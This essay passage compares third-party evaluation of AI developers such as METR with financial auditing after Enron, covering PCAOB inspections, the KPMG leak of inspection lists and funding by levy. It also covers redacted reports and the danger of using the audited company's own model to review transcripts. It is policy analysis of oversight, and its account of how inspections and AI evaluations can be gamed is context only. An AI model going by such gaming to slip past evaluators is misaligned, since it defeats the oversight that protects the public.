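Financial auditing has faced the same question for much longer. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the previous year's audit and another $27 million for other services. American accounting firms mostly checked one another's work at the time, an arrangement close to Hurwicz's circle of guards. Deloitte & Touche had reviewed Andersen and given it a clean report, which became public in January 2002, weeks after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

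In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The Act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over the role after five years.

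Auditors still fail the first test of independence, because the companies they audit pay them. They do better than METR on others.

| | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Auditor of a US listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No fee; free use of models | No fee; free tokens | The audited company pays |
| Choice | OpenAI invited it | Anthropic invited it | A committee of the company's board appoints it |
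| Access | Data from dates OpenAI set | Internal data; Anthropic could decline requests | The records it needs; misleading it is illegal |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact | Anthropic could redact | A signed opinion that the company can't edit |
| Dismissal | OpenAI could end the visits | Anthropic could end access | The company must announce it and disclose recent disagreements |

Lawmakers could easily copy the rule in the last row for AI. A developer that ends an evaluator's access would have to announce this within days and say whether the two had disagreed, and the evaluator could publish a reply. The developer could then not dismiss an evaluator quietly, but it would not have to reveal trade secrets in the announcement.

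The PCAOB publishes how often its inspectors find that an audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Across all inspected firms, the rate rose from 29% of reviewed audits in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. Among the four largest American firms, it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so these figures don't estimate the rate for all audits. Such a finding also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. For example, stock that an auditor never checked may still have been in the warehouse.

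More than twenty years after Enron, the inspectors still find serious gaps in a large share of the work they review. This could mean that inspection doesn't work, or that it works well at finding problems. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tested whether inspection changes how auditors work by comparing foreign auditors the board could inspect with those in countries that had refused to allow it. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to report weaknesses in a company's controls and to warn that a company might not survive. The countries differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

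The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB. It appoints and can remove the PCAOB's members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties. The SEC answers to Congress and the courts, and Congress answers to voters, where Hurwicz thought such a chain could end. Each level deals with fewer decisions than the one below, so the chain can end without the SEC having to repeat every audit or anyone at the top having to understand every set of accounts.

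The board's inspections have failed in a way one would expect from Rahman's argument about secret tests. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff re-reviewed some of those audits before the inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over the leak and cheating on internal training exams. KPMG itself had reported the leak to the authorities, so its discovery depended partly on the firm that had benefited from the leak.

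The overseers at the top of the chain also face political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to merge the PCAOB into the SEC, though the provision didn't become law. The same year, a new SEC chair asked the PCAOB's chair to resign. An AI audit regulator would face similar pressure, and more of it if the government also wanted the regulated companies to beat foreign rivals.

### The case against relying on outsiders

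*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will.

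METR's record doesn't look like a captured organization's. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it criticized the August report too. But these examples show only that METR will criticize what it has seen, and Gyges's point about revocable access still stands. METR has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single company can shut it out of the industry. All of them could still object to the same kind of finding.

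Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year from other work, so it hardly depends on Anthropic, but it gains if customers trust Claude. After Enron, Congress restricted this kind of mixed interest for auditors of listed companies.

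A levy on all developers would deal with the payment problem better than donated tokens. The PCAOB gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, and its budget for 2026 is about $362 million. An AI regulator could scale the fee to a developer's revenue, so that small firms pay little. A company buying access to a frontier model could never afford its own audit of it, but thousands of customers can rely on a single published audit.

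Confidentiality is harder, because some information could help a rival or an attacker. The verifier could publish a fingerprint of the unredacted report, so that a court or committee that later obtained a copy could confirm that nobody had altered it. A second verifier could read the removed passages and publish only whether they supported the conclusions and whether the redactions were necessary. The public would still have to take someone's word, but a company would find it harder to mislead two verifiers it hadn't chosen than one it had chosen.

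Few people can do this work. Developers compete for the same experts and pay more than governments do, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has recruited well despite its lower salaries. AI can read more transcripts than any human team could, but METR's experience at OpenAI shows the danger of using the audited company's own model. Auditors could have a second developer's model read the same material and then check by hand where the two models disagree, though both models might miss some of the same problems.

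Audits also go out of date. If important changes to a system happen at random, once a month on average, an audit has a 79% chance of still describing the system accurately after a week and a 5% chance after three months. An annual audit of a fast-changing model would be wrong about something for most of the year. It can still be useful for things that change slowly, such as who has access to the grading code or whether staff can report a problem safely.

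Everything else should be checked again when it changes. The purchasing company could require its vendor to name the audited version of the checking model and to have each new version tested before that version approves payments. If an attestation showed that an unaudited version was running, the gateway would send orders over $100 to the office manager until a verifier had tested that version.
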